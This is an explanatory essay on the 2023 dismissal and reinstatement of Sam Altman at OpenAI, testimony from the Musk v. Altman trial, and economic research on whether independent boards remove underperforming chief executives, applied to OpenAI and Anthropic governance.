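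On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman consulted Microsoft about who should sit on the board that would oversee him, according to messages described in GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway.

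OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, already 22 November on the East Coast. Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and Bret Taylor and Summers would join D'Angelo on it. Altman told the court that he had insisted on replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). The departing directors still won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, neither Altman nor Brockman got theirs back, and the new board would have the dismissal investigated.

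### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). OpenAI published only a summary of the findings in March 2024, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers thought of particular accusations.

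According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, Altman was removed because of a loss of trust between him and the directors. WilmerHale thought the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These conclusions are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, but they leave open whether the dismissal was a good decision.

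OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed. Taylor also said that the old board's concerns had not been about product safety, OpenAI's finances or statements to customers. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, unless the investigators counted a false statement about a safety review as a problem of trust rather than safety. The distinction matters little for a board whose mission is to make AI safe, because it can supervise safety only if managers report truthfully on it.

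Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Another reason for caution is that Altman had helped to choose Taylor and Summers, the new directors who would review his conduct. Smith had warned Altman in the messages that "your future would be decided by Larry", and Altman replied that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him". Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The committee expressed confidence in Altman, but publishing the full report would have done more to answer such doubts.

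### Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence exists because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded into a business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* puts his demand at $150 billion, while GeekWire puts it at up to $134 billion. He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported a for-profit structure, had sued because he failed to gain control, and was trying to harm a competitor of xAI.

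The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public (2026)). Because the time limit barred both of his main claims, the jurors did not rule on Microsoft's role or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

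The verdict therefore does not indicate whether Altman misled the directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. The testimony is still valuable because the witnesses gave it under oath and lawyers for both sides questioned them. However, Musk's side chose much of it to support his case, and memories may have faded, since Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the events and Altman testified two and a half years after.

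### Why the directors gave way

Stokel-Walker wrote in November 2026 that the cause of the crisis is still disputed. The most common explanations are the directors' poor preparation, employees' financial interest, employees' loyalty to Altman, and Microsoft's offer. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

The directors' poor preparation is the best-documented problem with the removal. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Nadella told the court it had been "amateur city" and said he could never get a specific reason from them. Murati thought they had not followed "a process that could be trusted", although she had supplied much of their evidence. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would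 win and did not realise that her support could help decide it. Both criticisms can be fair, since the directors' plan depended on Murati and she had never agreed to defend it.

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want the dismissal reversed. Press reports that autumn described a planned sale of employee shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value earlier in the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. The letter's signatories wrote about the company's work and mission, but people seldom mention their own shares in a public letter, so its wording is weak evidence of whether money influenced them.

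The financial explanation is weaker for the period after Microsoft offered everyone jobs, because employees who believed Microsoft would match their unearned shares stood to lose much less by leaving. But they had no signed contracts, and a promise from Microsoft was not the same as cash from a sale that was weeks away. Sutskever, whose stake was presumably large, testified that he had not worried about losing it.

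Pachocki and others resigned on the first night, two days before Nadella made his public offer. Those resignations are the best evidence of loyalty to Altman and Brockman, or at least of anger at how the directors had treated them. The letter is weaker evidence, because employees signed it for different reasons and could see who had not signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (SarkariForms, a site that reposts news). Murati was the first to sign, although she had complained in writing about Altman's management a year earlier.

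Microsoft's offer did the most to make the threat credible. Without it, 750 people would have had to find jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. The software company Salesforce also made an offer to OpenAI's researchers (Search Engine Journal, 2023), but only Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella had publicly reminded customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need".

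The offer also undermined the directors' best argument for holding out. When OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered, as Sutskever remembered it, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit's directors could defend this position if closing the company would stop dangerous work. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work without nonprofit oversight. Sutskever thought that destroying OpenAI might serve the mission in extreme circumstances, but definitely not in these.

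The timing suggests that the directors could have withstood the first wave of resignations. They talked to Altman over the weekend, but on Sunday night, after two days of pressure, they still refused his terms and hired Shear. Murati told Altman that night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". They gave way only after Nadella had made his offer and nearly all the staff had threatened to accept it. If Murati was right, the directors cared less about how many employees resigned than about where those employees would go.

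Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won", and Microsoft's money did make the threat more serious. Nadella, however, testified that hiring Altman was not his preference. He feared that OpenAI's staff would go to a competitor, and he wanted to "hang on to the band". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*, Murati said that employees had organised the letter without Microsoft. Microsoft's offer could therefore help the revolt succeed even if Microsoft had not planned it.

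### What better preparation could have changed

The directors' explanation would have been the easiest thing to improve. An outside law firm could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo and put the accusations to Altman before the vote. The directors could then have told staff about one or two specific events, such as the disputed safety review. But every extra interview would have made a leak more likely, and Altman had enough support to respond effectively if warned. A detailed public statement might also have exposed Murati as a source and led to a lawsuit.

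The directors could also have tested Murati's support by asking her, before removing Altman, to stand in front of the staff and explain why she agreed with them. If she had refused, they would have known that they had no credible successor. Sutskever did not expect the employees to "feel strongly either way", so the directors had badly underestimated the value that would leave with Altman (*X* in the removal inequality). Asking a few trusted managers might have corrected that.

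The share sale was partly within the directors' control. They could have waited until employees had their money, or agreed with the investors beforehand that the sale would go ahead even if the chief executive changed. This would have removed one reason to sign the letter, although employees would still have worried about the value of the shares they kept. Waiting was also risky, because the directors thought they could not trust Altman and might lose their majority.

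The directors had less influence over Microsoft. Nadella's public statement on the Friday said Microsoft was committed "to Mira and the team", so he was at least willing to say that he could work with Altman's replacement. If the directors had given him their reasons and a plan for keeping the researchers, he might have waited longer before preparing to hire them. But the directors could not have changed his interest in retaining the people behind Microsoft's most important AI products, or cancelled the rights Microsoft held under contracts that OpenAI's board had approved years earlier.

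Staff loyalty to Altman was the hardest factor to change at short notice. He worked with employees every day, while McCauley, by Sutskever's account, came to the offices about as often as the board met. Directors can build their own relationships with senior employees, but this takes years.

A better-prepared board would probably have kept more allies and might have obtained better terms. It might even have kept Altman out if Murati had publicly supported the decision and Nadella had withheld his offer. With both opposed, even a flawless explanation would probably not have been enough to keep him out.

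### The board after Altman's return

D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. According to OpenAI, the new board gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer. This let Microsoft follow the board's discussions, which it had known nothing about before the dismissal. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the November messages, joined at the same time.

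The board also lost experience in AI safety. Toner had spent her career on the risks of AI, and Campbell testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. Christiano's appointment in 2026 restored some of that experience.

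Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A month earlier, the attorneys general had set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring that strengthened the Foundation's legal powers. But the directors in 2023 already had the legal power to remove Altman, and none of the conditions addresses a mass resignation or a partner ready to hire the staff.

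At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether his seat on the Foundation's board meant he could dismiss himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question at first, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

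## Whether independent boards dismiss failing chief executives

The dismissal of Sam Altman is a single, unusual case. Economists have studied thousands of chief executive departures at ordinary listed companies to find out whether independent directors are quicker than others to remove a chief executive whose company is doing badly. The best evidence suggests they are, though the difference in departure rates is a few percentage points a year and appears mainly at companies with very poor results.

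### How researchers identify dismissals

Companies seldom admit to dismissing a chief executive, because both sides usually want the departure to look voluntary. Researchers therefore sort departures by fixed rules, most often a set that Robert Parrino introduced in 1997. In the version that Guo and Masulis (2019) use in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, a departure counts as forced in any of these cases:

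- News reports state that the board dismissed the chief executive or forced them out, or they mention unspecified policy differences.
- The chief executive is under 60, and the reports do not give death, poor health or another job as the reason.
- The chief executive retires without at least six months' notice.

Guo and Masulis then searched more news sources and reclassified departures as voluntary if the person had left for a comparable job or for purely personal reasons.

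Studies using rules like these find that large American companies dismiss 2% to 3% of their chief executives a year. The most recent data, from Lyman's *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (2025), end in 2019. Of the 5,005 departures in that sample, 1,260 were forced, which works out at about 3% of chief executives a year. The risk of dismissal peaks at roughly 4% in a chief executive's early years in the job and then mostly declines. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) finds almost the same overall rate, 2.9%.

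The true rate of forced departures is probably higher than the published counts. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011) pointed out that a move like Eric Schmidt's that year, from chief executive of Google to executive chairman, would not count as forced under the usual criteria, whatever its cause. Lucian Taylor acknowledged that his own count, 2% a year for 1970 to 2006, "probably underestimates" the rate.

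### Comparing independent boards with others

Turnover-performance sensitivity is how much the chance of a chief executive's departure rises when the company does badly. A simple regression can test whether it is higher under an independent board:

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *I* + *d* × (*R* × *I*) + *e*

*Y* is 1 if the board forces the chief executive out in the following year and 0 otherwise. *R* is the company's share return minus the market's. *I* is 1 if most directors are independent and 0 otherwise, and *e* stands for everything the equation leaves out. Good results make dismissal less likely, so *b* is normally negative. The sensitivity is −*b* at a company without an independent board and −(*b* + *d*) at a company with one, so a negative *d* means that independent boards respond more strongly to bad results.

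Suppose *b* is −0.04 and *d* is −0.05. If a company goes from beating the market by 20% to trailing it by 20%, *R* falls by 0.4. The chance of a dismissal then rises by 1.6 percentage points (0.04 × 0.4) without an independent board and by 3.6 points (0.09 × 0.4) with one.

In his classic study *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (1988), Weisbach found that chief executives' departures followed poor results more closely where outside directors held over 60% of board seats than where they held under 40%. He counted directors as outsiders if they did not work for the company and had no extensive dealings with it or its senior managers. One of his measures of results was the change in a company's operating profit compared with its industry, because he reasoned that unexpected results reveal more about a chief executive than a steady level of profit does.

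Weisbach's correlation may not show that outside directors cause more dismissals, because directors are not assigned to companies at random. Independent directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already supervise managers strictly. Those companies would then have more independent directors and more dismissals, even if the new directors changed nothing.

Chief executives also influence who sits on their boards. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, followed American companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards become more independent when a chief executive leaves and less independent during the successor's tenure, especially after good results. One would expect this pattern if successful chief executives bargain for friendlier boards. A single bad year should do little to change directors' opinion of a chief executive with a long record of success,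 so the chance of dismissal might depend little on recent results, whoever sat on the board.

A better test needs boards to change for reasons unrelated to the chief executive. Britain came close to this in 1992, when the Cadbury Committee published a code recommending that listed companies have at least three outside directors and separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos found that chief executives left more often after this and that their departures became more strongly linked to poor results. Companies that adopted the code accounted for most of the strengthening of that link. But companies could decline to follow the code if they explained why, so those that adopted it may already have been planning to be stricter.

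### When the exchanges changed the rules

American companies had less choice about board independence. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced requirements in 2003 for independent boards and independent audit, pay and nominating committees. Guo and Masulis studied 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009, comparing those that had to change with those that already met each requirement in 2001.

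About a quarter of these companies lacked an independent majority in 2001. They tended to be smaller and to have more volatile shares, so Guo and Masulis matched them with similar companies from the same industry. The regression extends the one above, and its main term is the product of three variables: whether the company had to change, whether the new rules were in force, and how well the company had performed. This term separates the change in how sensitive dismissals were to performance at the affected companies from any general change in how boards behaved after the scandals.

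The raw dismissal rates already show the effect. These are for the third of company-years with the worst share performance:

| Companies in 2001 | Dismissed per year before 2005 | Dismissed per year from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked an independent majority | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Already had an independent majority | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The rate rose by 5.0 points in the first group and fell by 0.8 points in the second, a difference of 5.8 points. In the middle and top thirds, the difference was about 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

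The full regression gives a smaller estimate because it covers all levels of performance. Guo and Masulis estimate that, at the companies that had to change their boards, a fall in share return from 23% above the market to 20% below it raised the chance of a dismissal by 1.5 percentage points before the rules. The rules added another 2.4 points. When they measured performance by operating profit instead, the rules added 2.0 points to an earlier rise of only 0.4, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

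An independent nominating committee also made dismissals more responsive to performance, even at companies where most directors were already independent. Once a company had such a committee, the same fall in share performance raised the chance of a dismissal by 2.0 percentage points more. This increase was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee, at least when Guo and Masulis measured performance by share returns. Earlier studies would have struggled to separate the committee's effect from the board's, because 95% of companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee.

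The requirements for independent audit and pay committees had no detectable effect. This makes the main result more convincing, because general strictness after Enron, or a flaw in the method, should have made these requirements appear to have an effect too.

Dismissals are rare, so the estimates depend on a few hundred of them, and matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) calls the clean evidence on mandatory independence "limited and contested" and notes that the new definition let some companies reclassify existing directors as independent. However, Guo and Masulis found a stronger effect at companies that started further from the requirement and so had to replace or add more directors, as one would expect if new directors rather than reclassification caused the change.

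At an ordinary company, these results would be a good reason to object to an executive such as Daniela Amodei sitting on the nominating committee. They matter less at Anthropic because the Trust chooses most of the directors, whatever the committee prefers.

### Departures that look voluntary

The usual rules for deciding which chief executives were forced out can make boards look more passive than they are. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) instead estimate how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Their sample includes 2,727 departures from American companies between 1993 and 2011.

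Their simpler method treats the departure rate at the best-performing tenth of companies as the normal rate, made up of retirements and other departures unrelated to results. Any higher rate elsewhere is the work of poor performance. If *P* is the departure rate at a given level of performance and *N* is the normal rate, the chance of a performance-induced departure is

(*P* − *N*) / (1 − *N*)

In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 7.7% in the best tenth. The estimated share whom poor results would push out each year is therefore (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12%. Dividing by (1 − 0.077) includes those whom poor results would have pushed out if they hadn't already been leaving that year.

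Across all companies, poor performance caused an average of 4.4% of chief executives to leave each year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-induced departures even at the best-performing companies, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures. In a similar sample, Parrino's rules classify only 2.8% of chief executives as forced out each year.

The gap consists of departures that are wrongly classified under the rules as unrelated to results. The rate of "voluntary" departures was 6.8% a year in the best-performing twentieth of the sample and 13.7% in the worst. The two rates should be about equal if these departures were really voluntary. Age explains much of the difference. Under the rules, almost no departure by a chief executive over 60 counts as forced, yet older chief executives also leave more often after bad results.

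Parrino's rules suggest that boards seldom dismiss founders, which fits the idea that founders are hard to remove. But Jenter and Lewellen's measure showed no sign that founders were less likely than other chief executives to leave because of poor performance. Boards may push founders out quietly, or founders may give up when things go badly. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it is better evidence that failing chief executives leave than that directors force them out.

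Four in ten chief executives still keep their jobs through five years of worst-in-class returns on assets, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Many Companies Aren’t Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs*. Jenter and Lewellen's figures imply a similar share. If 18.7% leave each year, about 35% (0.813⁵) remain after five years.

### How reluctant directors are

Whether 2% or 3% a year is too few dismissals depends on how many a board acting only for shareholders would make. Taylor estimated that number with the same model he used to measure directors' private costs of dismissing someone. In the model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's profits and from other information, such as changes in market share and how the chief executive spends their time.

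Without those private costs, boards in the model would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year instead of 2%, according to The Fiscal Times. Profitability would rise by only 0.5%. Boards already remove the worst leaders, so most of the others dismissed would be bad but not terrible. They would also do some damage before the board recognised the problem, and replacing each one costs money.

Taylor's estimate of directors' private costs varied greatly with company size, and was close to zero among the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. He suggested that these directors have a higher public profile and worry more about their reputations. Private costs were also lower after 1990, when shareholders were more active. OpenAI and Anthropic attract as much attention as any company in that larger half, so their directors may feel similar pressure. But outside opinion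 can also favour the chief executive, as it did at OpenAI in 2023.

Jenter and Lewellen's work gives two reasons to treat Taylor's estimates with caution. If his 2% dismissal rate misses many chief executives whom boards quietly pushed out, directors are less reluctant to dismiss than he calculated. His model, like most of its kind, also assumes that a chief executive's ability never changes, which would make results from four years ago as informative as last year's. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards give results from three years ago about a third of the weight of last year's and mostly ignore anything older. Boards may discount older results because they believe that a leader who once suited the company no longer does.

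Lyman extended Taylor's approach to test whether independence makes boards less reluctant to dismiss chief executives. Boards with more independent directors seemed to regard replacing a chief executive as about 15% less costly than other boards did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lyman divided boards at the median, where 83% of directors were independent, whereas the 2003 rules that Guo and Masulis studied affected boards where fewer than half were. Lyman's result could still be consistent with theirs if gaining an independent majority changes how a board behaves but adding more independent directors after that changes little. Lyman also lacked board data for 65% of his sample, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

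Even directors with no private reasons to hesitate would find it hard to decide whether to dismiss a chief executive. In Lyman's model, about 40% of a board's initial uncertainty about a chief executive's ability remains after fifteen years, because so much else affects profits. Roughly one in four chief executives near the top of the pay scale is less able than the average replacement would be, but has had good luck that the board mistook for skill.

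Boards also mistake bad luck for poor management. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 1,590 departures between 1993 and 2001. When the part of a company's performance due to its industry fell from the top quarter of the range to the bottom quarter, the chance of a forced departure rose by about half, although a chief executive does not control the industry. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* compares companies whose shareholder returns over a year were just above zero with those just below. Chief executives of the companies just above zero were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs, a reduction of about half the usual risk, although such a small difference in returns is almost no evidence of ability.

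Guo and Masulis showed that chief executive turnover is more sensitive to performance at companies with more independent boards. But a board can respond strongly to poor performance and still dismiss the wrong people.

### Does independence raise a company's value?

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) found that large American companies with more independent boards performed no better over the long term. It also found some signs that companies did worse when their boards were made up almost entirely of independent directors. These results bear on dismissals because, if independent directors are better at removing weak leaders, their companies should eventually be worth more.

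Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) found that investors nevertheless value these directors. Using the same event-study method that researchers apply to chief executives, they found that share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died suddenly. At a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $85 million, far more than any director's pay.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Bhagat and Black compared companies that had chosen their own boards, and a company in trouble is more likely to add independent directors. Even if a new director slightly improves a failing company, that company will still look worse than a healthy one that didn't need to add a director. Studying sudden deaths avoids this problem because companies don't choose when they happen.

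Companies also need different boards. One with a simple business may do best with nearly all independent directors, while one with secret or highly technical work may need more insiders who understand it. If each already had the board that suited it, comparing them would show no link between independence and performance, even though losing a good director would hurt either company. So the drop in share prices after directors' deaths is not evidence that companies should have more independent directors than they do. The drop may also partly reflect the loss of a particular person's skill and contacts.

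The gains from better dismissals would be hard to see in averages. If 1,000 companies suffered the fall in share performance that Guo and Masulis describe, the 2.4-point increase would mean 24 more dismissals. Even if each of those 24 companies became 20% more valuable, the average gain across all 1,000 would be 0.48%, which is less than many shares move in a day.

Later research has tried to isolate the effect of independence on performance. Guo and Masulis cite a study by Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis, which used the fact that some areas have many more potential directors than others. Companies in those areas can recruit independent directors more easily, regardless of how their business is doing. The study found that independence improved performance, but it excluded the largest quarter of companies, which can recruit from anywhere. Duchin and colleagues used the rule changes instead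 and found that the effect depended on how easily outsiders could learn about the business. The average effect is therefore probably small, with benefits at some companies and harm at others.

### Chief executives whose companies are thriving

These studies mostly test whether directors dismiss chief executives when shareholders are losing money, but a mission-driven board may need to dismiss one who is making shareholders rich. OpenAI's value was rising fast when its directors dismissed Altman, so *R* in the regression would have been very high and the predicted chance of a dismissal close to zero. Board independence would hardly have raised that chance, because Guo and Masulis found that the new rules increased dismissals only in the worst-performing fifth of their sample.

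Guo and Masulis also excluded departures that poor performance could not explain, which are the cases most like Altman's. Mark Hurd, for example, left Hewlett-Packard in August 2010 for violating its standards of business conduct, although its shares had outperformed the market by 101% over his five years as chief executive. Guo and Masulis noticed that dismissals for breaking laws or company rules had become more common at the companies that had to make their boards more independent, relative to the other companies.

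The most relevant evidence for a mission-driven board suggests that independent directors will sometimes remove a successful leader over conduct. But many of those dismissals followed internal investigations into matters such as manipulated earnings, which companies had opened under pressure from the federal markets regulator. The directors could point to a specific rule, and keeping the chief executive might have brought penalties. A director who thinks a company is releasing AI models too quickly may have neither a clear violation to cite nor a regulator demanding action.

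Jenter and Lewellen also studied chief executive departures after four kinds of corporate misconduct. Departures linked to poor performance rose sharply, but others did not. Misconduct seems to have made boards less patient with bad results, so they would dismiss a chief executive over a smaller decline. It would have mattered much less for a chief executive with excellent results.

In Taylor's study, a company's profitability was a poor predictor of whether the board would dismiss its chief executive, because directors also paid attention to many other things. But in an ordinary company, things like market share and new projects matter mainly as signs of future profit, so a director who acts on them can expect shareholders to benefit eventually. If Anthropic's directors dismissed a chief executive for refusing to delay a profitable but dangerous model, they might have little evidence afterward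 that they had been right, because the harm would not have happened.

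## What helps or hinders independent directors

Two boards with the same share of independent directors can supervise a chief executive very differently. The quality of supervision seems to depend on what the directors can find out, how close they are to the chief executive, and whether they joined the board before or after the chief executive took office. Strict supervision may also have drawbacks, such as less innovation. The research covers ordinary companies and start-ups, so any conclusions about OpenAI or Anthropic are inferences.

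### How easily outsiders can understand the company

Understanding a business can help an outside director stop bad plans without also stopping good ones. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested this by measuring how hard each company was for outsiders to understand. Its index of information costs used the profit forecasts that stock analysts make for investors. A company scored higher if few analysts followed it, if the analysts disagreed, or if their forecasts were badly wrong.

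To get around the problem that companies choose their own boards, Duchin and colleagues used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. In 2000, 36% of the sample had not met that standard. By 2005 those companies had raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points relative to the others. The study then related only this predicted increase to changes in performance:

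Δ*V* = (*β* + *γ* × *C*) × Δ*I*

Δ*V* is the change in performance, Δ*I* is the change in the share of outside directors, and *C* is the information cost, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). If *γ* is negative, outside directors help less at companies that are harder to understand.

The published version of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* reports that adding outside directors improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. The effect sizes here come from the 2007 draft and may differ from the final ones. Raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points, or about one more on a board of ten, raised the return on assets by 2.9 percentage points where *C*, the index of how hard information is to get, was 1 and lowered it by 3.9 points where *C* was 3. The effect fell by 3.4 points for each one-point increase in *C* and reached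 zero at about 1.85, near the middle of the scale.

These estimates are too large to take literally. In the draft, the same extra director raised a company's market value relative to its assets by 19% at the companies that were easiest to understand, and cut it by 31% at the hardest. Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, found a more basic problem. Among companies that had been similar beforehand, those affected by the law did not increase their outside directors significantly more than the rest, so there was no increase predicted by the law to study. The two groups had also been on different paths before the law changed. They found the same weaknesses in other studies that use these rule changes. It is still plausible that uninformed directors can do harm, but the best-known evidence for it is weak.

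Knowledge of the industry seems to help. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found that companies manipulated their reported earnings less when independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. Chief executives also received less excess pay when more such directors sat on the pay committee.

The finances of a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable models, are probably easier for outsiders to understand than the safety of its models. Many analysts will follow Anthropic's finances now that its shares are listed, but their profit forecasts don't help anyone judge whether a model hides what it is doing. A typical outside director would therefore probably supervise the company's spending fairly well but its safety decisions poorly. Directors who know the technology themselves, such as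 Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI, should be better at supervising safety decisions.

### Why a strict board may learn less

Directors get much of their information from the chief executive they supervise. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who wants the board's advice but also wants to stay in control. The board needs information to advise well, but that information also makes it better able to overrule the chief executive. Because an independent board is more likely to overrule the chief executive, he or she has a reason to tell it less.

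A simplified version shows how this can make a friendly board more effective. Let *A* be the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, *K* the chief executive's loss from being overruled, and *m* the chance that an informed board would overrule them. The chief executive shares the facts only if

*A* > *m* × *K*

If *A* is 4 and *K* is 10, the board gets the facts only if *m*, the chance that it would step in, is below 0.4. A strict board that would step in 60% of the time therefore hears nothing and may not notice the problem. A friendlier board that would step in 30% of the time gets the facts and corrects some of the mistakes.

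This result is theoretical and assumes that directors can get the facts only from the chief executive. It also depends on whether directors can commit themselves in advance. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) models a board that both advises and monitors. If the board cannot commit itself in advance and the chief executive knows much more than it does, the best board leans towards the chief executive. If it can commit itself, the best board leans against the chief executive.

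A board that exists partly to refuse the chief executive cannot become much less strict without losing its purpose. So although the theory seems to recommend friendly directors at an AI company, where the chief executive knows much more than the board, the better inference is that such a board needs information the chief executive does not control. OpenAI's agreement with California partly provides this by giving the chair of the safety committee everything the Group's directors regularly receive. Managers still prepare those papers, so regular private meetings with safety staff would probably add more.

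### What board minutes record

Board meetings are private, so researchers can seldom observe what directors do with the information they get. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering one year per company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates, according to the working-paper version (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011).

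The boards wholly or partly disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. Managers presented a single option for 99% of the issues. Directors asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took an initiative on 8.1%, for instance by changing the terms of a lease before approving it. But an average meeting dealt with about six items, and in 63% of meetings the board asked for more information, took an initiative or did not vote in line with the chief executive at least once.

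Rare disagreement in the minutes could mean that the directors were passive, or that the chief executive brought only proposals they would accept. The minutes cannot show which, because they leave out conversations before the meeting. They do record at least two cases in which a board pressed a chief executive to leave without any public sign of it, which supports Jenter and Lewellen's view that the usual counts of forced departures miss many of them.

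Eleven companies in one country are a small sample, and the directors had unusual incentives. Government ministers appointed them, they earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on the company's results. These features make the companies less typical of business in general but more like Anthropic in one way, since a body with no interest in profit chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

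If AI companies' boards work similarly, they will exert most of their influence through questions and requests, and very little by voting against management. Kolter's testimony supports this: he said OpenAI's safety committee held models back far more often by asking for data than by formally requesting a delay. The lack of any known vote by Anthropic's Trust directors against the founders would then be weak evidence that those directors are passive.

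### Friends, classmates and former colleagues

*It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examines whether friendships between directors and chief executives, which the stock exchanges' independence tests mostly ignore, affect oversight. It covers the 100 largest American companies on Fortune's list from 1996 to 2005. Kim's dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (2009), includes the study and explains how it identified social ties. A director and a chief executive counted as tied if they shared two of the following: university, military service, region of birth, academic subject and industry. One shared trait was enough if both were also tied to the same third person.

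Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards had an independent majority by the usual definition, but only 62% did when not counting directors with social ties to the chief executive. At the drug distributor Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the thirteen directors were independent by the usual definition, but only five of those ten had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the other five came from the same town and university as the chief executive and had given that executive's son a job.

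Boards with an ordinary independent majority paid their chief executives about as much as other boards, but those whose majority was also socially independent paid $3.3 million a year less, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Chief executives' jobs also depended more closely on performance under these socially independent boards.

Shared traits are a rough measure of friendship, because two people born in the Midwest who both studied engineering may never have met. Companies with socially tied boards may also differ in other ways that affect pay. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) deals better with that second problem. It follows companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, and examines what happened when directors died or retired, since these departures change a board's ties for reasons mostly unrelated to the company's results.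 More ties between directors and the chief executive lowered the company's value, especially where little else restrained management, and companies with more ties made worse acquisitions. Powerful chief executives were also more likely to gain directors with ties to them. But a company still chooses who replaces a dead or retired director, so the method removes only part of the bias.

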